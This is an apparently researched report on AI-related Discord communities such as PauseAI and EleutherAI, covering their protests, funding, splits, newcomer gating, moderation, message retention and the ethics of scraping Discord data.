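British protests have grown. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, recalled that only two people came to the first one, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance has since doubled about every seven months and treats this as evidence that a mass movement is possible. It argues that public concern follows a bell curve, so as AI improves, more and more people will become worried enough to act.

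If attendance doubled every seven months, the 300 marchers in February would grow to about 700 in November, which is consistent with both reports. But this is a very loose test, because attendance was doubling every five months if 1,000 people came and only about once a year if 500 did. The trend also starts with two people, so early growth was bound to look dramatic. And since other groups brought people to the February march, some of the growth reflects PauseAI's choice of allies rather than its own recruitment.

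### Money and the October deadline

PauseAI says its whole international organisation spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, or under $200,000 a year. Volunteers did most of the work. A 2025 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, let it advertise four paid positions. That Christmas, supporters offered to match €21,000 of donations.

In June 2026 PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October. It needed at least $300,000 or so a year to keep its executive team and hold two training conferences, and wanted $1 million to expand as planned. This minimum was at least 50% more than its average past spending, mostly because it now had professional staff. PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year to run, and its funding from PauseAI Global lasted only until the end of June.

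The November march took place after both dates, so at least the British group was still functioning. PauseAI may still not have raised the $300,000, because volunteers can organise a march without salaries and a national chapter could survive the loss of the international team. The surge of new supporters in September may have helped. Donations of $15 from 20,000 of them would have covered a year at the minimum level, but it is unclear how many gave anything.

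### Stop AI and the break with PauseAI US

PauseAI has had two notable splits, one about breaking the law and one about how to talk about opponents. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had been active in PauseAI, left because it would not support illegal protests. They founded Stop AI in 2024 to use non-violent civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

Stop AI was much smaller than PauseAI but good at attracting attention. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) recounts that in November 2025 a member of Stop AI's defence team served a subpoena on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The same month, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, the group fell into a crisis over whether one of its senior members had abandoned nonviolence. Stop AI later said it had removed both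 founders during 2025 and that it remained committed to nonviolence.

The break with PauseAI US took longer. PauseAI US, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, does a lot of conventional lobbying. In April 2026, for example, it planned four days in Washington where volunteers would learn to lobby and then meet their congressional offices (*PauseCon US*). Its demands are close to PauseAI's, and in November 2025 PauseAI still listed Elmore in its own leadership team.

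The disagreement was about Elmore's public criticism of individuals. When Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk, took a job at Anthropic and published a long explanation, Elmore replied "Sellout" and called the explanation "grade A cope". Carlsmith thought that companies like Anthropic might well destroy humanity's future. The interviewer in *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* had felt some sympathy for him but began to wonder whether that was too forgiving.

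In June 2026 PauseAI described PauseAI US only as a separate organisation with different leaders and a different approach. Readers pressed it to say more, and later that year Fournes emailed supporters to say that PauseAI no longer endorsed the American group's current leadership. PauseAI said that campaigners should criticise what people do, not their character. It thought that attacking people's character was incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence and made it harder for them to change their minds. It also said that it still wanted to work with people in the United States.

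Elmore believes that working for an AI company is wrong, that defending one is also wrong, and that people in the industry easily ignore polite criticism. She has also argued that public condemnation brings in donations and recruits. Some people who disliked her manner still thought PauseAI had drawn the line in the wrong place. They said campaigners have to judge whether a company's leaders can be trusted, which means judging their character by their past actions. Others complained that Elmore had attacked people who largely shared the movement's aims.

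PauseAI's stated principle seems too broad. It would be difficult to campaign against a company for breaking its promises without implying anything about the people who made them. The practical case for separation is stronger, because the two groups share a name and most newcomers could not be expected to know that they had different leaders. One British supporter recalled hesitating to join PauseAI UK because Elmore's posts seemed to represent the whole movement. Several people also suspected that large donors were avoiding PauseAI because they disliked PauseAI US, which would have mattered a great deal to a group with four months of money left.

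The split affected American volunteers most. They could stay with PauseAI US, which had the staff and contacts in Washington, or work with the international body, which had just disowned the US group's leaders. Both groups kept the name, so the confusion that had helped cause the split continued.

### Campaigns that rely less on Discord

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, also has a public Discord server, but depends on it less than PauseAI does. Volunteers on PauseAI's server do much of that group's work, whereas ControlAI's staff develop policy proposals and brief legislators themselves. ControlAI's supporters add pressure by writing to their representatives, which they can do through its website without speaking to anyone. The server keeps enthusiasts in touch, but the briefings would probably continue much as before if it closed.

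Pull the Plug recruits through a web form. For a march in December 2026, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asked for people's name, email address and postcode, and how they wanted to help, from planning actions to making art. It also let them choose a group to march with, such as trade unionists or students. This gave the organisers a list they could sort by place and skill, which Discord does not provide by default. Mills reported that hundreds of people came to the march, which Pull the Plug organised with Extinction Rebellion.

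*National Walkout to Freeze AI*, from the American campaign Irreplaceable, announced a walkout on 20 October 2026 in partnership with 18 organisations, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. People signed up on the website and waited to hear where their nearest site would be. Established organisations like these partners already have members, mailing lists and local branches, so to reach a large audience the campaign did not need to build a community on a chat platform first.

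Discord made sense for PauseAI, which began with one person in the Netherlands and a few sympathisers across several countries. They had no local branches to meet in, and a server was free. The disadvantage is that Discord favours people who already like it. If a campaign wants to include nurses and trade unionists, many of them may prefer WhatsApp.

### The youth protests in Nepal and Morocco

In September 2025 young people in two countries used Discord on a far larger scale. Nepal's government had blocked most major social media platforms, adding to anger about corruption. More than 100,000 people joined a server where protesters shared news and argued about what to do next. The prime minister resigned on 9 September after police killed protesters and crowds set fire to government buildings. Members of the server then debated who should lead an interim government and voted for Sushila Karki,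 a former chief justice, who took office on 12 September.

Later that month an anonymous group in Morocco opened a server called GenZ212 to demand better hospitals and schools. It also passed 100,000 members within weeks, and they voted there on whether to continue protesting. The government promised more money for health and education, but the prime minister kept his job despite the protesters' calls for his dismissal.

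Each of these servers had at least 65 times as many members as PauseAI reported in 2024. All of the groups used Discord, so the difference must lie mainly in what they were campaigning about. Nepalis and Moroccans were angry about things they could already see, such as corrupt officials and poor hospitals, while PauseAI was asking people to act on a danger that most had never thought about.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that easy mobilisation can leave a movement weak. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and sound equipment, and in the process learned to make decisions together and trust each other. A movement that uses social media to fill a square within days skips that work. It may look just as strong, but it often has no accepted way to choose representatives, negotiate or change tactics when the government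 responds.

Morocco's protests fit this argument fairly well, but Nepal's fit it less well because the server's members agreed on a candidate. However, only a few thousand voted, nobody could check whether they were all Nepalis, and Karki's appointment also depended on talks with the president and the army.

PauseAI has had nearly the opposite problem, having spent three years training volunteers and writing rules for a movement that remained small. Its leaders, who have read this literature, say they are preparing for a sudden rise in public concern that an organised group can turn into political pressure. September 2026 looked very much like such a moment, and PauseAI had already said in June that newcomers were arriving faster than it could take them in.

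The main limit on onboarding is people's time. If each one-on-one call takes an hour, handling 200 applicants a month requires 9 to 23 onboarding volunteers working the advertised hours. At that rate, if one in ten of 20,000 new supporters wanted to volunteer, calling them all would take ten months.

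## Who gets in, and who may speak?

Almost anyone can join the Discord servers of EleutherAI and PauseAI, but newcomers may still be unable to see some channels or post in them, and the regulars may not take them seriously. EleutherAI lets newcomers read nearly everything but asks beginners to stay mostly quiet. PauseAI welcomes beginners but hides its teams' channels from them until they sign up as volunteers.

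AI Village's *Discord Community* describes stricter rules than either group's. New arrivals to this server for people interested in AI security can see only one channel until they introduce themselves and someone gives them the "Villager" role. Discord's settings can control access in this way, but they can't ensure that anyone answers a newcomer's question.

### EleutherAI asks beginners to watch

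In its *Eleuther FAQ*, EleutherAI advises newcomers to look around first, read the rules and find out who is working on what. They can then introduce themselves or send a private message to the leader of a project that interests them.

EleutherAI tells people new to machine learning that its server is "not really a place for beginners", encourages them to read the channels, and links to friendlier servers such as those of fast.ai and LearnAITogether. By late 2026 it described its community as one for researchers and asked people who wanted to learn about AI research to "primarily observe". This is only a request, so beginners can presumably still post questions, but other members may ignore the questions or suggest another server.

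The group's 2022 account of itself sounds much more welcoming. Phang and colleagues recalled the novices who led projects within weeks, and wrote that members felt free to ask questions about projects they weren't working on.

EleutherAI gives no reason for the change, which may be smaller than the two descriptions suggest. The FAQ is undated, but it mentions a forthcoming blog post on "transformer math" that EleutherAI published in April 2023, so the advice to beginners was probably in place within months of the 2022 paper. Both descriptions could have been true of the same server, since Phang and colleagues were recalling a few exceptional people, and someone with little computer science may know plenty of mathematics.

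Interest in language models surged, which probably brought in many more beginners. EleutherAI also hired staff and shifted from building models to studying them. Laurence Golding, the web developer who spent a month collecting text for the Pile, would probably find it harder to contribute to an interpretability project.

Beginners now have a separate way in. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* describes an annual five-week online internship in which staff and experienced members mentor people with little research experience. Interns get more help than people who just turn up in a channel, but places are presumably limited. EleutherAI counts more than 200 monthly active members and more than 150 "community researchers". It doesn't say how many arrived as beginners, so we can't tell whether newcomers do better or worse than in 2022.

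Watching can still be worthwhile. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) draws on interviews with developers from 14 open language-model projects. One interviewee said that experts, including developers from companies that otherwise keep their work closed, regularly answered questions on EleutherAI's server. But even Eric Hallahan, the "lurker" who became a lead author, eventually had to post. A beginner who takes the current rule literally may never find out when they know enough to post.

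### PauseAI asks for a commitment first

The main barrier at PauseAI is a form. PauseAI's *Join the Operations Team* gives the steps, as they stood in March 2026, for someone who wants to help maintain the website and other software:

1. Fill in the join form and confirm the volunteer agreement, which brings the volunteer role on Discord.
2. Open the #volunteers channel, which is invisible without that role.
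3. Click a button in the pinned post there to get another role, "view team channels".
4. Join #operations-team and read its recent messages to see what the team does.

The form collects a name, an email address, a country and any skills or other details the person wants to share, according to PauseAI's privacy policy (2026). *PauseBot*, the documentation for the group's Discord bot, describes how the bot records each new member's username, joining date and roles in a database, and how changes in the database can assign new roles automatically. When a newcomer gets a role for a particular country, the bot emails that country's coordinator.

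Nobody seems to judge whether applicants are good enough. The operations team says people can learn any of the skills it needs, and it doesn't require a CV or a minimum number of hours.

In its growth strategy, PauseAI counts anyone who fills in the form as a member. A member formally becomes a volunteer after finding a team, offering time and signing the agreement, and can then get a PauseAI email address. Volunteers who handle members' personal data must also sign a confidentiality agreement.

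PauseAI asks newcomers for some commitment before it shows them its teams' work. EleutherAI shows its work to everyone but expects people to have some knowledge before they join the conversation. An undecided visitor would find EleutherAI easier to assess, but someone with no technical training who was already worried about AI would probably get further at PauseAI.

### Moderators and the company

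A server's moderators can remove people only from that server, so somebody banned from PauseAI's server can still talk on EleutherAI's. Discord can disable a person's account, which removes them from every server.

| | Server moderators | Discord |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Mostly volunteers | Employees, with automated systems |
| Rules they enforce | The server's own, plus Discord's | Discord's Community Guidelines |
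| What they can take away | Messages, the ability to speak, access to that server | Features, an account, or an entire server |
| How long it lasts | As long as they decide | Hours to a year, or permanently |
| How to appeal | However the server allows | Through the app |

PauseAI expects its moderators to monitor the server daily and pass any safeguarding concern to a designated contact. That person can respond with anything from an informal reminder to a permanent ban from all PauseAI spaces, including events, and can restrict access to channels while looking into a complaint. Under the code of conduct, complaints about this person or senior leaders would go to an outside contact, but PauseAI lists that contact as "to be confirmed".

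*Addressing interpersonal harm in online gaming communities* (2022), a study of Overwatch players, explains that moderators can watch public channels but not private ones, so they rely on members to report what happens there. This is awkward for PauseAI, whose onboarding team contacts newcomers by private message. Its rules forbid adults from privately messaging a minor without a parent or guardian's knowledge, but Discord doesn't show members each other's ages.

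Discord generally begins with light penalties. Discord's *Remediation* describes five levels of account standing, from "good" to "banned". Someone who posts a forbidden image might lose the ability to post images for a few hours. After repeated violations, Discord can suspend the account for a month, then a year, and eventually ban it permanently. The worst offences bring an immediate permanent ban. Most violations expire after 90 days, according to Discord. Members of a server that seriously breaks the rules can receive violations too.

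Discord (2026) reports that in the year to March 2026 it permanently disabled about 3.2 million accounts for reasons other than spam, and another 47.8 million for spam. It also removed more than 230,000 servers, about 27,000 of which had at least 200 members. People appealed penalties on 585,307 accounts, and Discord withdrew a penalty from about 10% of them. Discord gives no separate figures for AI communities.

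Discord received 11.1 million reports of harassment and bullying that year but disabled only 16,288 accounts for these offenses. Several people can report the same incident, and Discord took milder action against about 237,000 accounts. Even so, the gap suggests Discord leaves most ordinary unpleasantness to each server's volunteer moderators.

Deciding who should be held responsible for a whole server is harder. Platformer's *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users* gives a first-hand account of a 2023 meeting where Discord staff discussed this. Owners may not know what people are posting on a busy server, and moderators who fall out with an owner sometimes post forbidden material to get the server banned. A campaign that keeps its community on Discord therefore has to trust its moderators not to sabotage the server, as well as to manage the conversation.

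### Evidence from gaming and open-source communities

The available studies of Discord moderators and of newcomers to open-source projects did not cover AI safety servers, so they can suggest what might go wrong on one but not how often it does.

Jiang, Kiene and colleagues interviewed 25 moderators for *Moderation Challenges in Voice-based Online Communities on Discord* (2021). Because speech leaves no record unless someone records it, the moderators struggled to gather evidence of rule-breaking and sometimes relied on hearsay, which could lead to false accusations. EleutherAI mostly avoids this problem by holding nearly all its discussions in writing.

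Text channels still need someone to watch them. In *Teen Vigilance* (2026), teenagers said moderators weren't always available when trouble started, and one described a troll who sent explicit images immediately after joining. Some servers had "ticket bots", which let members privately report problems to moderators.

Extra moderators may help at busy times. *Pride and Professionalization in Volunteer* describes a scheme in which volunteers and Discord staff jointly moderated LGBTQ+ servers during Pride Month. The researchers interviewed the employee who ran it and 11 moderators, and judged that it made moderation more effective, but those 12 people were assessing their own work. PauseAI could also need extra moderators after a burst of publicity like the one in September 2026.

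Most research on newcomers is about software projects. *A First Look at Developers' Live Chat on Gitter* (2021) analysed 749 conversations between developers by hand and more than 173,000 others automatically. Of the messages that nobody answered, 30% arrived during a busy conversation about something else. This could easily happen at EleutherAI, where Phang and colleagues admitted that having only a few discussion channels led to "cross-talk and chaotic discussions". The Gitter paper advises people to follow up or ask elsewhere, but a nervous beginner may take silence as a rejection and leave.

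*Software Solutions for Newcomers' Onboarding in Software Projects* (2024), a literature review, draws on a model of 58 barriers newcomers face, such as not knowing how a community expects people to communicate. *An Exploratory Study on the Evidence of Hackathons' Role* (2023) lists others from earlier research, including weak English, distant time zones, cultural differences and missing technical knowledge.

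Some barriers are harder on women. *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?* (2023) cites a field study of five software teams that found gender bias in 73% of the barriers the team members had identified. This figure doesn't show how many women gave up because of those barriers.

### Are the gates worth it?

The best argument for EleutherAI's rule is that experts' attention is scarce at such a small institute. If beginners' questions filled the research channels, the people best able to answer them might stop reading. Beginners now have many other places to learn, so they lose less by holding back than they would have in 2020.

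A campaign group has more reason to worry about its reputation, because outsiders may blame it for anything people post on its server. PauseAI's agreement at least lets it distinguish its volunteers from people who only clicked a link.

PauseAI's gate is harder to justify as a security measure. The steps it describes include no identity check, so a hostile visitor could fill in the form and click the button. PauseAI would then have a record of the account and could take the role away. But the records also create a risk, because the bot lets administrators and other authorised users download a file of every member and their roles, which would be useful to somebody who wanted to harass activists.

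Restrictions on joining or speaking also let insiders make decisions that newcomers can't see. *It's Great Because It's Ran By Us* (2025) studied teenage moderators from a selective server that Discord's own staff had created. Prospective members had to pass an exam and then apply, but the criteria for accepting them were never made public. At EleutherAI, the regulars decide in practice what counts as research-level discussion.

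At PauseAI, even volunteers who can see every team channel may not learn why the leaders chose a campaign. The advisory council is invitation-only, and its members can challenge the executives but must respect their decisions. Yet under the group's growth strategy, members should do as much as possible in public, partly because openness makes PauseAI easier to trust. Hidden team channels fit poorly with that advice, although almost anyone willing to sign up can see them.

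People without the right language, habits or spare time are the least likely to get in. *Alternative to Discord*, a post from PauseAI's server, called the platform a "HUGE barrier to entry for your average uncle on the street". It proposed using Telegram for newcomers and keeping Discord for core activists. The post offers no data, and people already put off by Discord weren't on the server to reply.

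Meeting times also exclude people. PauseAI's operations team meets on Wednesdays from 5pm to 6pm UTC, which is convenient in Europe but starts at 10:30pm in India and 1am on Thursday in China. Volunteers there can contribute in writing but will find it harder to get to know the people who run the team.

EleutherAI could reduce the drawbacks of its rule by giving beginners their own channel, a remedy that the 2024 review describes for software projects. Their questions would then be easier to see and wouldn't interrupt research. Beginners might also feel less intimidated about asking. But experienced members, whose time the present rule protects, would have to visit the channel often enough to answer.

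## How much of the discussion survives, and can outsiders see it?

Most messages on a Discord server last as long as the server does, and members can search them years later. Outsiders see very few of them unless a member republishes them or somebody copies them in bulk, which Discord forbids.

In their 2022 account of EleutherAI, Phang and colleagues described almost all of the group's discussion as "publicly accessible and searchable". By contrast, the open-source programmer DeVault (2021), in *Please don't use Discord for FOSS projects*, called Discord a walled garden and objected that free and open-source software (FOSS) projects there don't own their chat logs. Eden (2023), in *Discord is not Documentation*, liked the platform for quick help and thought it perfect for "ephemeral communications", which suggests it is poorly suited to archiving research.

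Discourse's *the death of community memory* (2025) goes furthest in criticizing chat as a record. According to Discourse, groups now make technical decisions and explain their work in chat, where all of it effectively disappears after a few weeks. After that, the group has only its members' memories, which it loses when they forget or leave. Discourse makes forum software, so it stands to benefit from this argument, and its example is Slack, not Discord. But the description partly fits EleutherAI, which had lost many core members to other jobs by 2023. PauseAI's new leaders also moved their decisions from Discord into shared documents, apparently for a similar reason.

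Phang and colleagues were thinking of anyone willing to join the server, and their claim is accurate for those people but not for someone who relies on a search engine.

### What members can find and Google can't

Discord says it keeps messages until users delete them, so a member can search a server's history back to the day it began. Members can filter the results by author, channel, date or type of content, such as links or files. Someone who joined EleutherAI's server in late 2026 could look up what Sid Black said about Mesh TensorFlow in 2020, unless Black had since deleted it. Members can't search channels that their roles hide from them. PauseAI's team channels, for example, are hidden from anyone who hasn't signed up to volunteer.

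Search engines rely on crawlers, programs that read web pages and follow the links on them. Crawlers can't do this on Discord, where a reader normally needs an account and membership of the server. According to a reply in *Surface Discord channels in search*, a thread on a feedback forum for the search engine Kagi, a workaround would require each server's owner to invite a special bot, and anyone who clicked on a result would still have to log in and join. By contrast, the forum software Discourse detects crawlers and gives them a special layout so that they can read everything on a public site.

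Having to join the server is a small obstacle for someone who already knows about EleutherAI, since joining takes a minute. It is a much larger obstacle for a student whose training run fails with an error that EleutherAI's members solved in 2021. The student will search the web for the error, find nothing, and have no reason to suspect that an answer exists.

Discord plans to open some messages from servers listed in its directory to search engines in mid-December 2026. This should let outsiders find more of the discussion, but not the messages of safety groups too small to be listed.

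### How messages and files disappear

Discussion is most often lost because newer messages push it out of sight, not because someone deletes it. On a busy server, this can happen to a useful explanation within hours, and members then have to search for it. Searching works well if the explanation contains a distinctive term, such as the name of a software library, but badly if people wrote "that fixed it" or "try the other one". A newcomer may not know there is anything to look for. EleutherAI's overlapping conversations must have been especially hard to follow later.

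Other losses are permanent, at least for members. The table summarises Discord's current documentation.

| What happens | What members can still find | What Discord may keep |
|---|---|---|
| New messages push an old one out of view | The message, through search | The message |
| Someone deletes a message | Nothing | A copy of a public post, for 180 days to two years |
| An author deletes their account | The author's messages, no longer tied to the account | The messages, plus the email address and phone number for at least 180 days |
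| Someone with permission deletes a channel or server | Nothing | Database backups, for 30 to 45 days |
| Someone pastes a file's link outside Discord | The file, inside Discord | The file, although the outside link expires |

Users can edit or delete their own messages without asking the people who replied. If one person in a technical argument deletes everything they wrote, the replies remain without the messages they answered. Users can do this only while they have access to the channel, so anyone who wants to remove old messages has to do it before leaving the server or ask Discord for help. Deleted messages can also matter to people far outside the server, as those of the suspect in the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home did.

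When someone deletes their Discord account, their messages remain but no longer show who wrote them. Discord may also delete an account that has been inactive for two years. A volunteer who collected text for the Pile in 2020 and later stopped using Discord might now be anonymous in the conversations that record their contribution.

Administrators can delete a whole channel. After EleutherAI's members chose a name in 2020, Connor Leahy announced that one channel was no longer needed and would be removed within days. He said anyone who wanted to archive something from it should "do so now". The announcement can still be read because EleutherAI reprinted it in its first retrospective, where the channel's name appears only as "#deleted-channel".

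A server can also disappear if the wrong person gets control of it. In *A Need for Viewing all Server Message History*, Kara described how a server for people interested in social reform lost its contents after a moderator made someone an administrator without permission and that person let in a bot that wiped it. Another user reported in *If a server is deleted, keep an automatic backup for 30+ days* that a hacker had taken over a friend's account and deleted a server with more than two years of chat. Discord's support staff reportedly said the data was lost immediately.

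Both stories are unverified complaints on Discord's feedback forum. They are consistent with Discord's retention policy, though, which mentions backups but gives server owners no way to restore from them. An open campaign group with determined opponents would be unwise to keep its only copy of anything important on Discord.

Outsiders may still have a copy of a server's messages after the community has lost its own. *How to delete a Discord server*, a guide from a company that sells deletion software, warns that logging bots store messages on their own machines and that public scraping databases may have copied the server while it was live. Some bots erase their data when an administrator removes them, but others keep it indefinitely.

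People once used Discord as a free file host, uploading images there and linking to them from other websites. In 2023 the company decided to stop this, mainly to hinder the spread of malware. Engadget's *Discord is switching to expiring links for files shared off-platform* reported that links shared outside Discord would stop working after 24 hours.

The change affected people who had never thought of Discord as storage. In *A lot of Trackmania maps will be broken in a few months*, resir014 (2023) explained that players of the racing game Trackmania had built tracks with custom road signs whose images loaded from Discord links. Once the links expired, the game would show its default signs instead, and some tracks would lose the signs that gave drivers directions.

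Discord's *API Reference*, its documentation for programmers, now says only that links to uploaded files have "a preset expiry time". Each link contains a timestamp and a signature. Discord renews the link automatically for anyone viewing the file in the app, but a copy on another site stops working when it expires. If an EleutherAI member posted a graph in a channel, other members can still see it there, but a blog post that linked directly to it would no longer show it. Links to server icons and custom emoji don't expire.

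Discord generally doesn't store what people say in voice channels, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), so what was said in EleutherAI's voice reading groups survives only if someone recorded it, took notes, or remembers it.

### Who gets credit for an idea?

EleutherAI worked in open channels and accepted the risk of being scooped, which is when someone else publishes a researcher's idea first. Phang and colleagues worried most about companies and well-funded university laboratories, which had the staff and chips to finish an experiment sooner.

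Every Discord message has an identification number that encodes the time of posting to the millisecond, which gives an author good evidence of when an idea appeared. To check this, a reader has to join the server and find the message, and its author may have edited the text since then. Readers can no longer check a message if its author or a moderator has deleted it.

EleutherAI's members therefore created public records that they could cite. They wrote up some findings on the group's blog without turning them into formal papers, and they cited their own tweets. The 2022 paper's reference list includes a 2021 tweet by Stella Biderman that begins, "Gee Stella, #EleutherAI sure hypes rotary embeddings a lot." (Rotary embeddings give a language model information about the position of each word in a text.) The tweet has a date, and readers could find it without joining a Discord server.

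Phang and colleagues admitted that these measures weren't always enough. Tweets aren't reviewed, and they can be deleted as easily as Discord messages. The method also works best for people who are already visible. As one of the group's leaders, Biderman could draw attention to a finding, but a pseudonymous member who made a helpful remark in a channel depended on someone else to remember it.

EleutherAI's retrospective reprinted the message in which a member named jbuster guessed that adding "unreal engine" to a description would improve AI-generated pictures. It also showed the first picture made with the trick. Without the retrospective, few people outside the #art channel could have connected jbuster with an idea that spread so widely. Credit is even harder to establish for ideas the group kept quiet, such as its early work on chain-of-thought prompting.

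It is hard to tell how often outsiders took ideas from the server, because Phang and colleagues name no cases and give no count. Copying would also be hard to prove, since people can read a channel without posting, and two groups that read the same new paper often have the same next idea. Sharing ideas openly was probably a reasonable risk for hobbyists with other jobs, but a doctoral student who needs publications to find work has much more to lose.

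### Getting the discussion onto the web

The simplest way to make a discussion available to outsiders is to summarize it. EleutherAI's retrospectives preserve dozens of messages that search engines can now find, but the members who compiled them said they chose what was funny or flattering. Papers are written more carefully but are even more selective. If members publish what worked and leave the failures in the chat, outsiders may waste time repeating them.

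Answer Overflow, an open-source tool, publishes Discord messages on ordinary web pages and sends Google a list of those pages. An administrator adds its bot to the server and turns on indexing for a particular channel. The bot works forward from the channel's oldest messages, which can take a few days, and then checks for new ones about every 24 hours. The service is free to set up, and hundreds of communities use it.

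*We have a Discord now. You can view the Q&A from Google* (Iaso, 2026) describes a typical use of Answer Overflow. Tigris, a data storage company, opened a Discord server where customers could ask for help, and set up Answer Overflow so that other people could find the answers without joining the server.

Answer Overflow can't make Google include its pages in search results. The tool is also designed for help channels that follow a recommended format, and its pages work best for a clear question followed by an answer. An argument about alignment that several people join and leave over three evenings doesn't easily fit on such a page.

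Question-and-answer sites, such as Stack Overflow for programmers, give each question its own page and title, with the answers below it, and readers vote for the best ones. On Discord, people discuss several subjects at once, and an answer may come ten messages after the question. *DISCO* (2022), which introduced a dataset of software developers' Discord chats, proposed tools that could summarise such conversations or extract questions and answers from them. Question-and-answer sites are slower and more formal than Discord, however, and a half-formed conjecture that people enjoy discussing on Discord would make a poor question on Stack Overflow.

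Publishing a channel also lets people outside the server read it. Answer Overflow lets a server treat acceptance of its rules or a forum's guidelines as consent to publication, and these settings produce the most publishable material. But a person who clicks "accept" to join a server may not realise that a future employer could soon find their mistakes through Google. If EleutherAI's members expected every message to appear on the web, some would probably share fewer uncertain ideas. The group could avoid this by publishing only a technical help channel.

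Communities can also move to software that gives them more control over their records. *Open-source Discord alternatives* (Alden, 2026) reported that some open-source projects began looking for alternatives after Discord announced age checks in February 2026. Mastodon, a social network, moved its discussions to Zulip, an open-source chat program that lets a community export its history. Stoat, which looks more like Discord, did not have an export feature.

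Owning the records doesn't ensure that anyone looks after them. Users of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, hold their discussions on Zulip and have a public web archive. In *Search engine indexing*, Rute (2024) noticed that the live chat didn't appear in Google at all. The archive did, but nobody had updated it for about a year. A successful public archive can also be expensive to run. LWN, the Linux news site that published Alden's article, once had to hide its readers' comments from anonymous visitors because so many scrapers were downloading its pages.

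All of these remedies take somebody's time. Screaming At My Screen's *"stop using Discord" is a very entitled ask* defends unpaid developers who choose the platform they find convenient, while accepting that Discord locks information behind an account and is hard to search. The same defence applies to EleutherAI in 2020, when it had no staff and its members were struggling to get their code to work. It is weaker in 2026, when EleutherAI is an institute with 15 employees.

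### Two billion messages in one dataset

Researchers can study Discord without waiting for communities to publish anything, but most methods raise questions of consent. The largest attempt is *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025), from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. The team started with Discord's server directory, where people can preview some servers without joining. They searched it for every combination of letters and numbers up to four characters long, and by 17 November 2024 they had found 31,673 servers.

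The team then chose 10% of the servers at random, 3,167 in all. From 17 December to 2 January it used Discord's programming interface to list the channels anyone could read and download their messages. It collected 2,052,206,308 messages from 4,735,057 users, going back to Discord's launch in 2015. Bots wrote nearly 18% of the messages. The rest average about 530,000 per server, which would take roughly 300 hours to read at one message every two seconds.

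The dataset is a good sample of the servers in the directory at the end of 2024, but not of Discord as a whole. It excludes private channels and communities too small for the directory. It also lacks messages that people had already deleted and servers that had closed or left the directory. Aquino and colleagues warn that the older material may be unrepresentative for these reasons, so the dataset may be unreliable for studying how communities fail.

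It also contains little about AI research. Games dominate the sample, and AI is not among the 40 most common keywords in the servers' descriptions. The least common of those 40 appeared in 1.14% of descriptions, so at most about 36 servers can have used AI as a keyword. Aquino and colleagues don't say whether any of the servers were concerned with AI safety. Any AI safety server in the directory had a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample.

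To protect people's identities, the team replaced each username with an invented one, using the same substitute every time so that a researcher could follow one person through a conversation. It also removed display names and scrambled user and message IDs, including user IDs that appeared inside the text.

Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee anonymity. The message text is probably the greatest weakness. They describe no attempt to remove real names or email addresses that people had typed. Each file's name also contains the real ID of its server, so someone could join the server, search for a sentence from the dataset and find the original message with its author's username.

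404 Media, in *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*, doubted that anyone would be comfortable with nearly a decade of their messages in a public file. Greenhalgh (2025), who built an academic career on similar methods, admitted in a post of the same title that the work would once have seemed interesting. But Greenhalgh had come to find such methods uncomfortably close to surveillance.

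Aquino and colleagues wrote that they had followed Discord's guidelines and that its terms treated the servers as public. According to Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*, those terms had explicitly forbidden scraping since at least 2020. A Discord spokesperson acknowledged that the researchers had apparently tried to protect people's identities, but said that they had still broken the rules and that the company was investigating. The programme chairs of ICWSM, a conference on social media research, arranged for downloads of the dataset to be temporarily suspended.

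Discord seems clearly right about its own terms. Consent is a harder question, because Discord's privacy policy warns users that strangers may read what they post in larger servers. Aquino and colleagues could reasonably say that nobody in a server with thousands of members should expect secrecy. But users who can normally delete a message can't delete it from a dataset that others have downloaded. Accepting in 2016 that strangers might read a remark did not mean agreeing to have it published permanently.

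Other people have copied Discord messages with far less care. Spy Pet, a service that 404 Media exposed in 2024, tracked what named users posted on different servers and which voice channels they joined. It sold access for as little as $5 and offered the data for training AI models, according to 404 Media's *A Spy Site Is Scraping Discord and Selling Users’ Messages*. Spy Pet claimed to cover about 14,000 servers, more than four times as many as the Brazilian dataset. That number fell to zero after Discord banned the accounts behind the service, according to 404 Media's *Discord Shuts Down Spy Pet Bots That Scraped Sold User Messages*.

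Searchcord, a search engine for Discord, showed chat histories without hiding usernames. Its developer said most people used it to look for things like textbooks and songs, but acknowledged that some had worse aims. The developer couldn't investigate disputes properly and ended up just removing servers. This took so much time that the developer closed the project and recommended Answer Overflow, which covers only communities that choose to take part.

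Two studies were more cautious. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026) used only channels that every member of one official server could see, and replaced usernames with codes. It acknowledges that a reader could still trace a message by searching for its words on Discord. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026) studied cybercrime communities on servers that required an invitation, though public websites listed the links. Its researchers judged that members could expect less privacy there than in a completely closed group. They masked identifying details, left out images and recordings, and kept the data on an isolated machine.

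Keeping a study's Discord data private protects the people in it but prevents other researchers from checking the results. This conflict would be especially acute for an AI safety server, because members discuss their employers, their politics and sometimes their fear of the future, often under usernames that friends would recognise.

### What outsiders know about AI servers

Most people who want to understand these communities have to rely on what members say elsewhere. EleutherAI's history comes largely from its own blog posts and papers, and PauseAI's from its website. Disputes tend to reach the public through forum comments. During the dispute over EleutherAI's part in the sparse autoencoder paper, only members could look for the thread on the server, so everyone else had to rely on descriptions of it.

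Leaked screenshots are another, less reliable source. They show only what the person who took them wanted to include, and they are easy to forge. Other members can compare a screenshot with the original messages if those are still there, but the public usually can't. A moderator who deletes an offensive message for good reasons may also remove the only evidence of how other members responded to it.

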